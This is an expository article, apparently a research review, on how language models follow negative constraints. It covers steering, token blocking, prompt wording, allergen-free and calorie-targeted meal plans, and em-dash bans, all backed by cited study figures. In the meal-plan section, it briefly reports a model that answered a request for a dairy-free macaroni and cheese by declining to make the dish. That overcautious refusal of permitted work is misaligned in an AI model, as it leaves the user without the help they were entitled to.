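Activation steering changes the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds to. Researchers look for a direction in the stream that corresponds to a property of the output, then push the stream along or against that direction while the model writes.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found such directions by subtraction. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in one instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for the data format JSON. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the last token of the plain prompt and $x_i^+$ is the one with the instruction, the direction $u$ is the average difference, scaled to length one:

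$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

On a new prompt, the program measures how far the stream $x$ already extends along $u$ and adds what is missing:

$$x' = x + (\bar{z} - x \cdot u)\,u,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average extent for prompts that contain the instruction. If that average were 8 and the new prompt stood at 3, the program would add 5 units of $u$. It does this in a single layer, at every token.

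Stolfo and colleagues tested four small models on format constraints such as "answer in lowercase". Without a written instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, compliance was between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

For word bans, the researchers first computed a direction from instructions like "ensure the word does not appear in the answer", but adding it made the forbidden word more likely. They computed the direction for including the word and subtracted it instead. Two models then used forbidden words less often, whether or not the prompt also contained the ban. In one example, a model told not to use the word "step" still wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

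The failure is consistent with the earlier finding that a forbidden concept stays active inside a model. The direction apparently captured the word much better than it captured the instruction to leave it out. The result doesn't show that written bans backfire, because in an ordinary prompt later attention steps can still use the text of the ban. That text is missing when the direction is added to a different prompt.

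*Don't Say It!* found its directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept and has its own direction. For each forbidden word, the researchers ran Gemma on "La parola vietata è" ("The forbidden word is") followed by the word, and selected the feature that responded most strongly, out of about 65,000. They then averaged the directions for all the words on the card and pushed the stream away from the average:

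$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at layer 29 of 34, $d$ is the averaged direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Selecting features this way is risky because a feature that responds clearly to a word may have little effect on whether the model writes it.

Later work has improved steering, but written instructions generally still do better. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues gave four Gemma models requests designed to elicit a particular concept and tried to keep it out of the responses. An LLM judge gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for leaving out the concept, following the request and writing fluently, which the researchers then combined. In their six comparisons, a written ban scored between 1.26 and 1.45, and the better of two steering vectors scored between 0.86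 and 1.21. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled examples to identify what sparse autoencoder features represent. Steering with these features worked much better than earlier results had suggested, but still did not fully match prompting.

Strong steering can also damage the rest of the answer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested several methods on maths problems that required a particular answer format. One version of the existing method SpotLight raised compliance with the format from 79.2% to 98.8%, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. Another version reached 95.4% compliance, with 78.7% of answers correct.

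Kang and Kim's own method steers the model by strengthening its attention to the instruction, and it checks every token. If steering changes the model's top choice, the new token must have had at least a set fraction of the old one's probability before steering. Otherwise the program weakens or drops the steering. This method reached 99.1% on format and 86.9% on answers. However, putting a few worked examples in the prompt reached 98.9% and 87.1% without changing the model's internals.

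The check can also prevent steering from overriding the strongest defaults. In the example above, "the" has an eighth of the probability of "Paris", so steering can never replace "Paris" if the required fraction is more than an eighth.

### Compliance and usefulness on the 194 cards

The table lists compliance and usefulness for each condition in the Taboo experiment. The last column shows how often the first token of the target word was among Gemma's ten most likely predictions given the description.

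| Model and method | Used a forbidden word or a form of it | Gave away the target word | Target in Gemma's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | | | |
| No ban | 64.4% | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| Ban in the prompt | 7.2% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Words blocked during writing | 0% | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Steering | 43.3% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning** | | | |
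| No ban | 70.1% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Ban in the prompt | 24.7% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Words blocked during writing | 0.5% | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning** | | | |
| No ban | 63.4% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| Ban in the prompt | 1.5% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| Words blocked during writing | 1.5% | 12.4% | 20.6% |

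The rows without a ban show that the cards forbid words the models use by default, but a plain instruction prevented most violations. Gemma broke the ban on 7% of cards, much lower than the 44% Rana measured where semantic pressure was highest. However, the models differ, and a 30-word description leaves more room to avoid a banned word than a one-word answer does.

With the ban in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's violations fell from 24.7% without reasoning to 1.5% with it, but reasoning may not account for the whole drop. Only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Reasoning about a ban usually mentions the forbidden words, so the penalty may have mildly suppressed them.

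Blocking nearly eliminated violations, but GPT-OSS-20B gave away the target word much more often than with a written ban. None of the prompts told the models to avoid the target, and blocking the related words makes every remaining word more likely, including the target. The paper doesn't specify whether the blocked runs also had the ban in the prompt. If they did not, the model without reasoning should be compared with its own results when there was no ban, where it gave away the target 12.9% of the time, and the block had only a small effect on that rate.

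Steering reduced Gemma's violations from 64.4% to 43.3%. The steered model's prompt never mentioned the forbidden words, so this result does not show how much steering would add to a written ban. Unexpectedly, 45% of the steered descriptions that people later read switched out of Italian, most often into English, French or Spanish. This may be because the selected features partly encoded the language of the word as well as its meaning.

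The researchers interpret the last column as evidence that steering keeps a description informative, since Gemma recognised the target more often from steered descriptions than from blocked ones. But 43% of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word or a form of one, and the game forbids those words because they are the best clues. A fair test would compare only the descriptions that obeyed the rule.

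The automatic guessers are also unreliable. GPT-OSS-20B served as a second guesser, and for its own blocked descriptions without reasoning, its top ten guesses included the target only 2.1% of the time, even though 17.5% of those descriptions contained the target word itself. This score therefore doesn't measure whether a reader could work out the answer.

Human guessers are a better guide, though there were only eight. The paper's percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 63 for blocked descriptions (38%), 9 out of 29 for steered ones (31%) and 15 out of 64 for prompted ones (23%). If blocking and prompting were equally good, a gap this large between them would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The blocked descriptions may also have had an unfair advantage, since anyone can guess a target word that appears in the text. Blocking could still produce better clues by forcing the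 model to find a precise paraphrase, as the researchers suggest, but this experiment can't confirm it.

People described words far better than the models did. Human guessers identified 95% of the words from other people's spontaneous spoken descriptions and 85% from carefully written ones. But the spontaneous descriptions broke the strict form of the rule 18% of the time, more often than Gemma's did with a written ban. Some of the models' descriptions obeyed the rule but were useless. With blocking, for example, one model described *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear.

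### Wording

Rewording the prompt takes the least work of the methods and requires no special access. It could also affect a lot of existing software. According to *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), about 31% of the prompts that programmers had written into their code contained at least one negative instruction.

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping prohibitions for hard limits, and replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each. The new instruction is phrased positively, but it is also far more specific, so either change could explain an improvement.

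Rewording "avoid Y" as "use only X" often changes the constraint. "Use only olive oil" may be easier to follow than "avoid butter" because it gives the model something to write, but it also rules out every other fat, which would exclude recipes the user would have accepted. There is little controlled evidence on this kind of rewording.

The experiments by Zhan and colleagues come closest. Besides exact word counts, they tested a requirement to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied 77.4% of the time when the instruction was positive, 55.3% when it was worded with "do not" and 44.3% when it was worded with "avoid". Most of the extra failures were answers that left out the keyword. With a seventh model included, the share of these answers rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid".

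The models thus seem to have treated "avoid" as a reason to leave out a word that the instruction required. This is a problem for anyone who writes a requirement as a double negative, but it is mildly reassuring if the goal is to keep a word out. If naming a word in a negative instruction strongly primed the models to use it, the keyword should have appeared too often, but repeated use was uncommon.

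"Avoid" is not at a disadvantage for every constraint. When Zhan and colleagues asked for JSON with certain fields and nothing else, the order reversed, with 13.1% compliance for the positive version, 16.1% for "do not" and 20.6% for "avoid". Nearly all the failures were invalid JSON.

Ambiguity to human readers doesn't explain the differences either. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models followed it 12 percentage points less often than the plain instruction. The best wording also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of eleven with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

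The position of a rule within a sentence may matter. The positive word-count instruction that scored 18 points below the plain one had the number at the end, but it also differed in other ways. Another positive instruction, longer than the plain one, lowered compliance by 6.7 points. Neither result shows where to put a rule in a long prompt.

There is even less evidence on repetition, but Kang and Kim tested emphasis, which people often use for the same purpose. On a standard test, marking the instruction with asterisks raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 73.5% to 75.3%, while quotation marks lowered it to 72.7%. These differences are small, so there is little reason to expect much from emphasis.

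### Matching the method to the constraint

A written instruction is the only one of these methods that can express a constraint on meaning, such as "no nuts" or "don't reveal the ending". Anyone can write one, but the model isn't guaranteed to follow it. A direct sentence with the requirement near the start is a reasonable first choice, and it is worth trying several wordings on the model being used.

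Blocking suits a short, closed list of strings, such as a brand name or a punctuation mark, where any appearance is a failure. Anyone who runs an open model can do it. Users of a hosted model can do it only if the provider's interface accepts a logit bias, and even then they can usually act only on tokens, which can also affect other words that contain those tokens. Backtracking over complete words requires control of the program that picks the tokens. Without that control, a user can still check the finished text and ask for another attempt. A written ban is a useful addition to a block because it can lead the model to plan a sentence that doesn't need the word, while the block prevents the word from appearing if the instruction fails.

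Steering is most promising for qualities that come in degrees. When Stolfo and colleagues increased the strength of a direction for brevity, a movie plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23, with no length instruction in the prompt. The method requires access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. The chatbots' developers do, but they can also train for compliance directly.

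## Recipes and meal plans with excluded ingredients and stated targets

When a user asks for a meal plan without nuts, the model has to identify which foods count as nuts and which products contain them, and then change the menu it would usually write. Many users also set a target, such as 2,000 kcal a day, which the model can only meet by choosing foods that add up to it.

### Fifty-six diets for people with allergies

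*The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (Niszczota and Rybicka, 2023) reports an early test in which ChatGPT wrote diets for imaginary people with food allergies. It received four requests for each of 14 allergens, ranging from a plain request to ones that added a second allergen or asked for a low-calorie diet, and a dietitian assessed the answers. Niszczota told Fox News that four of the 56 diets contained a forbidden allergen and that all four were supposed to be nut-free; ChatGPT had included almond milk.

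The violation rate was 4 of 56 diets, or 7.1%. The abstract of Niszczota's paper counts 56 diets, which matches 14 allergens at four levels each. Sosa-Holwerda, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, call them meals, as Niszczota did in the interview. The rate per meal would be lower, since a diet contains several meals.

A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 failures in 56 runs is about 3% to 17%. This is too narrow because it assumes 56 independent trials with the same chance of failure, and all four failures involved the same category. If each allergen appeared once at each level, nuts were the main allergen in only four diets, so ChatGPT may have failed nearly every nut-free diet and none of the others. Counting each allergen as a single observation gives one failure in 14, which is also 7.1%, but widens the interval to about 1%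 to 31%. The 7.1% average is also too high for someone allergic to fish and probably far too low for someone allergic to nuts.

The researchers entered their prompts on 28 January 2023, so the rate applies to a version of ChatGPT that is long out of date, though the kind of mistake is still instructive.

### The usual substitute

Almond milk is a common replacement for cow's milk, and people often think of such replacements as foods for those with allergies. *The Expansion of the Hellenic Food Thesaurus*, a survey of food labels in Greece, found that 71% of milk substitutes carried a milk-free claim and only 4% a nut-free one. Many products without a nut-free claim may still contain no nuts, but the labels show which allergen people associate with milk substitutes. A model trained on similar text could plausibly learn that almond milk belongs in an allergy diet, whatever the allergy.

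GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, made a similar mistake. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs*, gave versions of it the names of dishes and asked for recipes. For "low-fat and dairy-free clam chowder", the recipes tended to use coconut milk, which is dairy-free but high in fat. When the researchers added the original ingredient list to the prompt, the model correctly used soy or rice milk. In both mistakes, the model chose a familiar substitute that suits the most common version of the request but breaks the stated constraint.

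Ingredients can also be hidden in a product or a prepared dish. For *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 50 imaginary patients with kidney failure who were receiving haemodialysis, a treatment that filters the blood by machine. Such patients often have to limit potassium and phosphorus. Between February and April 2025, the researchers asked four models for a one-day menu for each patient.

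Three reviewers checked the menus for composite foods named without a description of their contents, such as "Spanish flan" or "Chinese bun". They found at least one in 70% of the menus from Claude Sonnet 3.7, 52% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini, 22% of those from Llama 3.1 and 20% of those from Gemini 2.5. Errors of all kinds averaged 1 per menu when the patient preferred a particular cuisine, compared with 0.48 when the patient did not.

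A composite food like the flan may suit the patient or may contain a forbidden ingredient, and its name doesn't show which. A search of the menu for forbidden ingredients would miss any in the flan, so counts of violations based only on a menu's text will tend to be too low.

### Asking for 2,000, 2,500 or 3,000 calories

Niszczota and Rybicka found that mistakes in portions and calories were more common than forbidden allergens. Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, studied such mistakes systematically with newer models. In May 2026, he asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft 365 Copilot for 35-day meal plans at three calorie levels, for a total of 315 days of menus. He used free accounts and wrote in Polish, as an ordinary user in Warsaw might. When a plan was incomplete or unclear, he asked for the missing days, weights or ingredients, but not for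 better nutrition. He then calculated each day's energy content with professional dietary software.

The table shows the average energy per day, with the number of days within 10% of the target in brackets.

| Target | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kcal | 1,711 (9 of 35) | 1,511 (0 of 35) | 1,758 (10 of 35) |
| 2,500 kcal | 2,152 (12 of 35) | 1,965 (2 of 35) | 2,212 (11 of 35) |
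| 3,000 kcal | 2,522 (8 of 35) | 2,629 (13 of 35) | 2,515 (6 of 35) |

All nine plans averaged below the calorie target, and only 71 of the 315 days (23%) came within 10% of it. Dobrowolski puts the typical daily shortfall at 284 to 546 kcal, using medians where the daily values were unevenly spread.

The models adjusted their menus to the calorie target. When the target rose by 1,000 kcal, the average rose by 811 kcal for GPT-5.5, 1,118 for Gemini and 757 for Copilot. The three rows would look alike if the models had ignored the target and written a standard menu. The table also suggests that the models consistently left something out, because random addition errors should have put the averages on both sides of the target.

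Dobrowolski suspects that the missing calories come from cooking fat, which some of the models frequently omitted. A tablespoon of oil contains about 120 kcal, so the typical shortfall equals two to five tablespoons a day. The other nutrients are consistent with this explanation. In GPT-5.5's 2,000 kcal plan, fat supplied 23.5% of the energy, while Polish standards recommend 30% to 40%. If the missing 289 kcal had all been fat, the share would have been about 35%. The same calculation doesn't work for Gemini's 2,000 kcal plan, where the shortfall is so large that filling it with fat alone would raise the share to about 45%.

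The prompt also required low cost, environmental sustainability and compliance with Polish guidelines, so the model had to meet the calorie target alongside other demands. Since each plan came from a single conversation, its 35 days are not independent. Dobrowolski cites other researchers who found smaller errors in shorter plans. In a set of ten-day plans, ChatGPT came within 10% of the target 70% of the time. Length may make the task harder, although the models and prompts also differed.

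In a second paper, *Compliance of large language model generated meal plans with polish dietary recommendations*, Dobrowolski (2026) scored the same 315 days on nine national guidelines. The prompt asked the models to follow the guidelines but didn't list them, so they had to supply the rules themselves. All three models kept red meat below 500 g a week throughout. None did well on the advice to eat wholegrain products at every meal, which GPT-5.5 followed on 0 of 105 days, Gemini on 6 and Copilot on 9.

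The models might have scored perfectly on red meat even without the instruction, because healthy meal plans usually contain little of it. The wholegrain rule is much stricter, because a single meal of white rice makes the whole day fail. If each of four meals had an independent 50% chance of including wholegrain food, only 6% of days would pass. Separating the effect of the guidelines from the models' defaults would require requesting the same plans without mentioning any guidelines.

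### Totals that fit the prompt but not the food

Shi and colleagues also asked for nutrient totals in their dialysis menus. A prompt might set limits of 850 mg of phosphorus and 2,900 mg of potassium. The researchers compared each stated total with the patient's goal and with the total they calculated from government food databases. In the table, a stated total counts as within the limit if it exceeds the limit by no more than 10%, and as correct if it is within 10% of the database value.

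| Model | Phosphorus: within limit | Phosphorus: correct | Potassium: within limit | Potassium: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 24% | 96% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% | 12% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 96% | 12% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70% | 6% | 76% | 20% |

All four models underestimated phosphorus and potassium on average, but a user who read only the stated totals would conclude that nearly all the menus from the first three models were safe. Writing a number below 850 is much easier than designing a menu that contains less than 850 mg of phosphorus, so a constraint can change the stated total without changing the food to match. The models are old, but checking the stated totals against the food applies to any menu that comes with its own totals.

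The study doesn't show that the limits caused the underestimates. Calcium and sodium also had limits, and their errors did not all go in one direction. The models may instead have had inaccurate figures for phosphorus and potassium.

Diet plans for phenylketonuria test the effect of a stated target more directly. People with this inherited disorder can't break down phenylalanine, a component of protein that damages the brain if it builds up in the blood. The body still needs some, so each patient has an individual daily allowance. Kulu, Süzen and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, invented eight patients with allowances between 200 and 750 mg. In February 2026, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for a one-day plan for each patient, once with a sparse prompt and once with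 a detailed one. Only the detailed prompt stated the patient's phenylalanine allowance and targets for energy and natural protein.

The sparse prompt therefore shows the default, and the detailed prompt adds the constraint. When phenylalanine was recalculated from a food database, the plans missed the patient's allowance by an average of 36.9% with the sparse prompt and 36.6% with the detailed one. The average error for energy was 16.2% and 17.1%, respectively. Stating the targets produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

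The detailed prompt may still have made the plans more cautious. The number that exceeded the allowance fell from 8 of 24 to 4 of 24, while the number below it rose from 16 to 20. The sample is too small to be sure the change is real, and each combination of patient, model and prompt had only one plan, so the results don't show how much a second attempt would have differed. Three dietitians who didn't know which prompt had produced each plan rated those from the detailed prompt slightly higher, at 3.34 out of 5 compared with 3.20, even though they were no closer to the prescription.

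Two of the patients were pregnant women of 25 with the same height and similar weights, but one had a phenylalanine allowance of 400 mg and the other 750 mg. All six plans for the first woman exceeded her allowance, and all six for the second fell below hers. The models could have produced this pattern by writing similar menus for both, with between 400 and 750 mg of phenylalanine, even though half of the prompts stated the allowance. That would be a default overriding a stated number, but two patients are too few to establish this.

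Another, simpler explanation is that the models miscalculated the phenylalanine in their menus. The totals they reported were wrong by an average of 30% for Claude, 53% for Gemini and 55% for ChatGPT. A model with errors that large couldn't reliably hit a target even if it abandoned its usual menu. Some of the error may come from the researchers' recalculation, which replaced special low-protein products with the nearest ones sold in Türkiye.

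### Keeping to the rule and losing the dish

A menu can also meet its constraints and still be of little use. In Shi and colleagues' study, o3-mini came closest to the patients' goals, with stated calories within 10% of the target in 80% of menus. But it also made the most recommendations that the reviewers considered far outside normal practice, in 34% of menus compared with 4% or less for the other models. For example, it suggested drinking "shots" of olive oil, which would supply the missing fat but which few people would do.

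A model may also decline the task altogether. CL-bench, a test by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures whether models can use information from long documents and conversations. Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks, each with a list of requirements. In one task, a user wants to develop a dairy-free oxtail macaroni and cheese for Thanksgiving. One answer respected the dairy ban but declined to make the dish. A verifier that searched for milk, butter and cheese would pass that answer even though it didn't provide the dish.

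The task was still possible with the ban. *ContextGuard* (2026), which describes a method for having models audit their own answers, used the same task as a case study. The first draft failed 10 of the 15 requirements, a draft written with reminders failed 2, and the recipe produced after the full audit and revision failed none.

GPT-3 made the opposite mistake, keeping the dish but losing the condition. Hwang and colleagues noticed that, given only a title, the model had trouble with qualifications and "tended towards a more generic dish". Asked for mini apple pies, it gave instructions for one large pie. For a "paleo paella", which should replace the rice with finely chopped cauliflower, it used whole florets. These observations come from pilot runs of a model that is now very old, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show what a default looks like in a recipe, where the title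 contains an unusual word but the instructions are the ones that usually go with the rest of the title.

The researchers responded by giving the model a complete recipe to revise, instead of a title. When the recipe was for mini apple pies, the revision kept the pies small. A user with an unusual constraint could also start from a recipe that already meets it.

### Default or missing knowledge?

The failures in these studies don't all fit neatly under an unregistered constraint, missing knowledge or a default.

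| Failure | Example | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint forgotten | First macaroni draft fails 10 of 15 requirements, the draft with reminders 2 | Requirements not registered, or registered and not applied |
| Category misunderstood | Almond milk in a nut-free diet | Missing knowledge or a default |
| Ingredient hidden in a product | "Spanish flan" with no list of contents | Too little detail to tell |
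| Dish pulled back to its usual form | One large pie for "mini apple pies" | Default |
| Target missed | 1,711 kcal a day for a target of 2,000 | Wrong food values, omitted ingredients or bad arithmetic |
| Unhelpful refusal | No recipe for a dairy-free macaroni and cheese | Ban obeyed at the expense of the task |

The large pie is the clearest case of a learned default overriding an instruction, because understanding "mini" takes no special knowledge. The dialysis totals are the best evidence of missing knowledge, since the models gave wrong values for foods they had chosen themselves. Either explanation could apply to the almond milk.

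Two measurements would separate these explanations. One is to make the same request without the constraint, which shows how likely the model is to include the forbidden ingredient when nothing rules it out. The other is to ask the model about the relevant fact in a separate conversation, such as whether almond milk is safe for someone with a nut allergy. If the model answers correctly and almond milk is common in its unconstrained menus, a default is the better explanation.

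None of these food studies made both measurements. Kulu and colleagues came close to the first with their sparse prompts, but the models estimated phenylalanine poorly, so both explanations remain possible. The online magazine Inverse describes a partial version of the second. ChatGPT correctly explained that dialysis patients should reduce potassium and phosphorus, but its week-long menu included spinach and avocado, both poor choices for them. It may have lacked the fact that spinach is high in potassium, and asking it about spinach would have settled that.

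Repeating a request can also help show whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Sosa-Holwerda and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT wrote a suitable haemodialysis diet, then gave incorrect plans when the researchers asked the same questions again. A complete lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation when a model sometimes succeeds, although the first answer may have been lucky.

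### Checking a recipe

The first step in checking a recipe is to turn the request into separate conditions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RecipeADQA*, do this for a large set of recipe questions. They split "I want a quick, low-sodium dinner suitable for children and free of nuts" into five conditions, and a recipe $r$ is an acceptable answer to a question $q$ only if it meets all of them:

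$$A(q) = \{\, r \in R \mid r \text{ satisfies } c \text{ for every } c \in C(q) \,\}.$$

$R$ is the collection of recipes and $C(q)$ is the set of conditions. "Low-sodium" still needs a number before anyone can check it.

Next, the checker expands each banned category into a list of foods. For nuts, the list would include almonds, cashews, hazelnuts, pecans, pistachios and walnuts, and products such as marzipan, praline and nut oils. The checker first has to decide, for example, whether to include peanuts. Niszczota and Rybicka's list of allergens separates peanuts from nuts, but many people who ask for a nut-free recipe want to avoid both. Searching for the letters "nut" can't replace the list, because it finds nutmeg and butternut squash but misses marzipan.

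Hospitals already use lists of this kind. *Food allergy safety*, a report from one large medical centre, includes a table of foods to avoid for each allergy at each meal. For a milk allergy, the breakfast entry lists several kinds of cheese, yogurt, cream and drinks that contain milk. Another table lists the allergens in each of the hospital's feeding formulas, so that staff don't have to guess from a brand name.

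The third step is to list the ingredients of every composite product. For a packaged food, this means reading the label of the brand the cook will use. If a menu lists only "flan" or "curry paste", the checker has to ask the model for a recipe or treat the item as unverified.

The checker then reads the method as closely as the ingredient list, because recipes often add oil, butter or a garnish halfway through. Finally, the checker uses a food database to recalculate any totals, counting everything used in the method.

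Suppose a user asks for a nut-free pasta dish for two with about 600 kcal per serving, and the model reports 615 kcal. The calorie values below are rounded.

| Ingredient | Where it appears | Energy | Nuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti, 200 g | Ingredient list | 720 kcal | No |
| Pesto from a jar, 80 g | Ingredient list | 360 kcal | Often pine nuts or cashews, so check the label |
| Cherry tomatoes, 150 g | Ingredient list | 30 kcal | No |
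| Parmesan, 30 g | Ingredient list | 120 kcal | No |
| Olive oil, 2 tablespoons | Method only | 240 kcal | No |
| Flaked almonds, 20 g | Method only | 120 kcal | Yes |

The ingredient list adds up to 1,230 kcal, or 615 per serving, which matches the model's figure. The method also adds oil and almonds, which bring the total to 1,590 kcal, or 795 per serving, about a third more than the user wanted. The word "nut" doesn't appear in the ingredient list, but the almonds violate the ban on nuts, and the pesto may as well.

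A language model can help draw up the list of forbidden foods, but it may have the same gaps as the model that wrote the recipe. For a serious allergy, the list should come from a medical source. The whole check is also worth repeating after any correction, because the replacement for one ingredient can break a different rule, as coconut milk did in the low-fat chowder.

### When no violations turn up

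Someone who has checked many recipes and found no violations may want to know how low the true rate could be. If each output has a probability $p$ of breaking the constraint, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

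Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent outputs with no violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut is slightly too high for small samples. Ten recipes without a forbidden ingredient are weak evidence, and even 300 only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. That rate would still be dangerous for someone with a severe allergy. A person who followed a new menu every day for a year would have a 97% chance of getting at least one with a forbidden ingredient.

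The outputs also have to be independent, and the prompts have to resemble the requests people will make. The 35 days of one meal plan don't count as 35 independent outputs, because a model that uses almond milk on Monday is likely to use it again on Tuesday. Running one prompt 300 times measures the rate for that prompt alone. A nut-free risotto is an easy request, so many successes with it would reveal little about cakes and biscuits, where almonds are much more common.

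## Asking for no em dashes

Asking a model not to use em dashes, the long dashes that mark an aside or a break in thought, is a clean test of whether an instruction can override a habit of style. The model needs no special knowledge to comply, and a comma, full stop or pair of brackets can nearly always replace the dash. A program can find every violation by searching for one character.

Many people have tried asking language models not to use em dashes. Around 2024, readers began to treat frequent em dashes as a sign that a chatbot had written a text, and 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that younger internet users began calling the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen".

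### Complaints, then an announcement

Users on OpenAI's forum have complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they told it not to. In the thread *Cannot get responses to not include dashes and em dashes*, one user had saved the rule in ChatGPT's settings and memory without success, and another had repeated it more than 20 times in one session. A user in *Please make it stop using em dashes!* found the dashes "back in abundance" two drafts after a reminder. In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user reported selecting a single sentence, asking ChatGPT to remove its em dash, and getting back another sentence with an em dash.

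These threads can't show how often the instruction fails, because people whose instructions worked had little reason to post. The single sentence is still informative because the request was the latest message in the conversation, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have lost track of it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes the new models as "better at adhering to custom instructions", which are preferences that a user saves once for all conversations. The announcement doesn't mention em dashes, and two of its sample answers from GPT-5.1 contain them. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when custom instructions rule out em dashes (reproduced in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters*).

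OpenAI's own account made a weaker claim, calling ChatGPT "better at not using em dashes" if the user forbids them in custom instructions, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*, OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained one. Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes when told not to.

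OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed or give failure rates from before and after. Gizmodo guessed that custom instructions now carried more weight, but the announcement is equally consistent with further training on em dashes specifically or a filter on the output. Only a general improvement in following instructions would help users with other stylistic requests. One user quoted by thezvi noticed fewer em dashes in GPT-5.1 but many more colons.

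Digital Trends also reported that the change worked only through the settings and that a request in the chat might not be enough, but it described no test. OpenAI's statement covers only custom instructions, so it doesn't show that requests in a chat fail. Before the change, users had reported failures with both methods.

### Twelve models, ten essays

The most detailed measurements come from *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026). Freeburg, an independent researcher, asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model received a plain request and a second version that asked for flowing prose without markdown, which uses ordinary symbols for formatting, such as asterisks for bold text and hash signs for headings. A program counted the em dashes and markdown features. All figures in the table are per 1,000 words.

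| Model | Em dashes, plain request | Em dashes, no markdown | Markdown features, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (three topics) | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
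| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second request eliminated markdown in every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which still used a little. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. For most models, each figure comes from about 10,000 words, so GPT-4.1 dropped from roughly 106 dashes to 91, which could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from roughly 91 to 2.

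Freeburg sometimes says GPT-4.1 used em dashes (9.10) despite "explicit suppression", but the request mentioned only headings and lists, so using dashes broke no instruction. A separate run with four models did test a ban, by adding "Do not use em dashes" to the no-markdown instruction.

| Model | Plain request | No markdown | No markdown and no em dashes | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
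| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 100% |

The plain requests gave different averages in the two runs. GPT-5.4's average fell from 1.43 to 0.75 with the same request, which shows how much an average over ten essays can vary.

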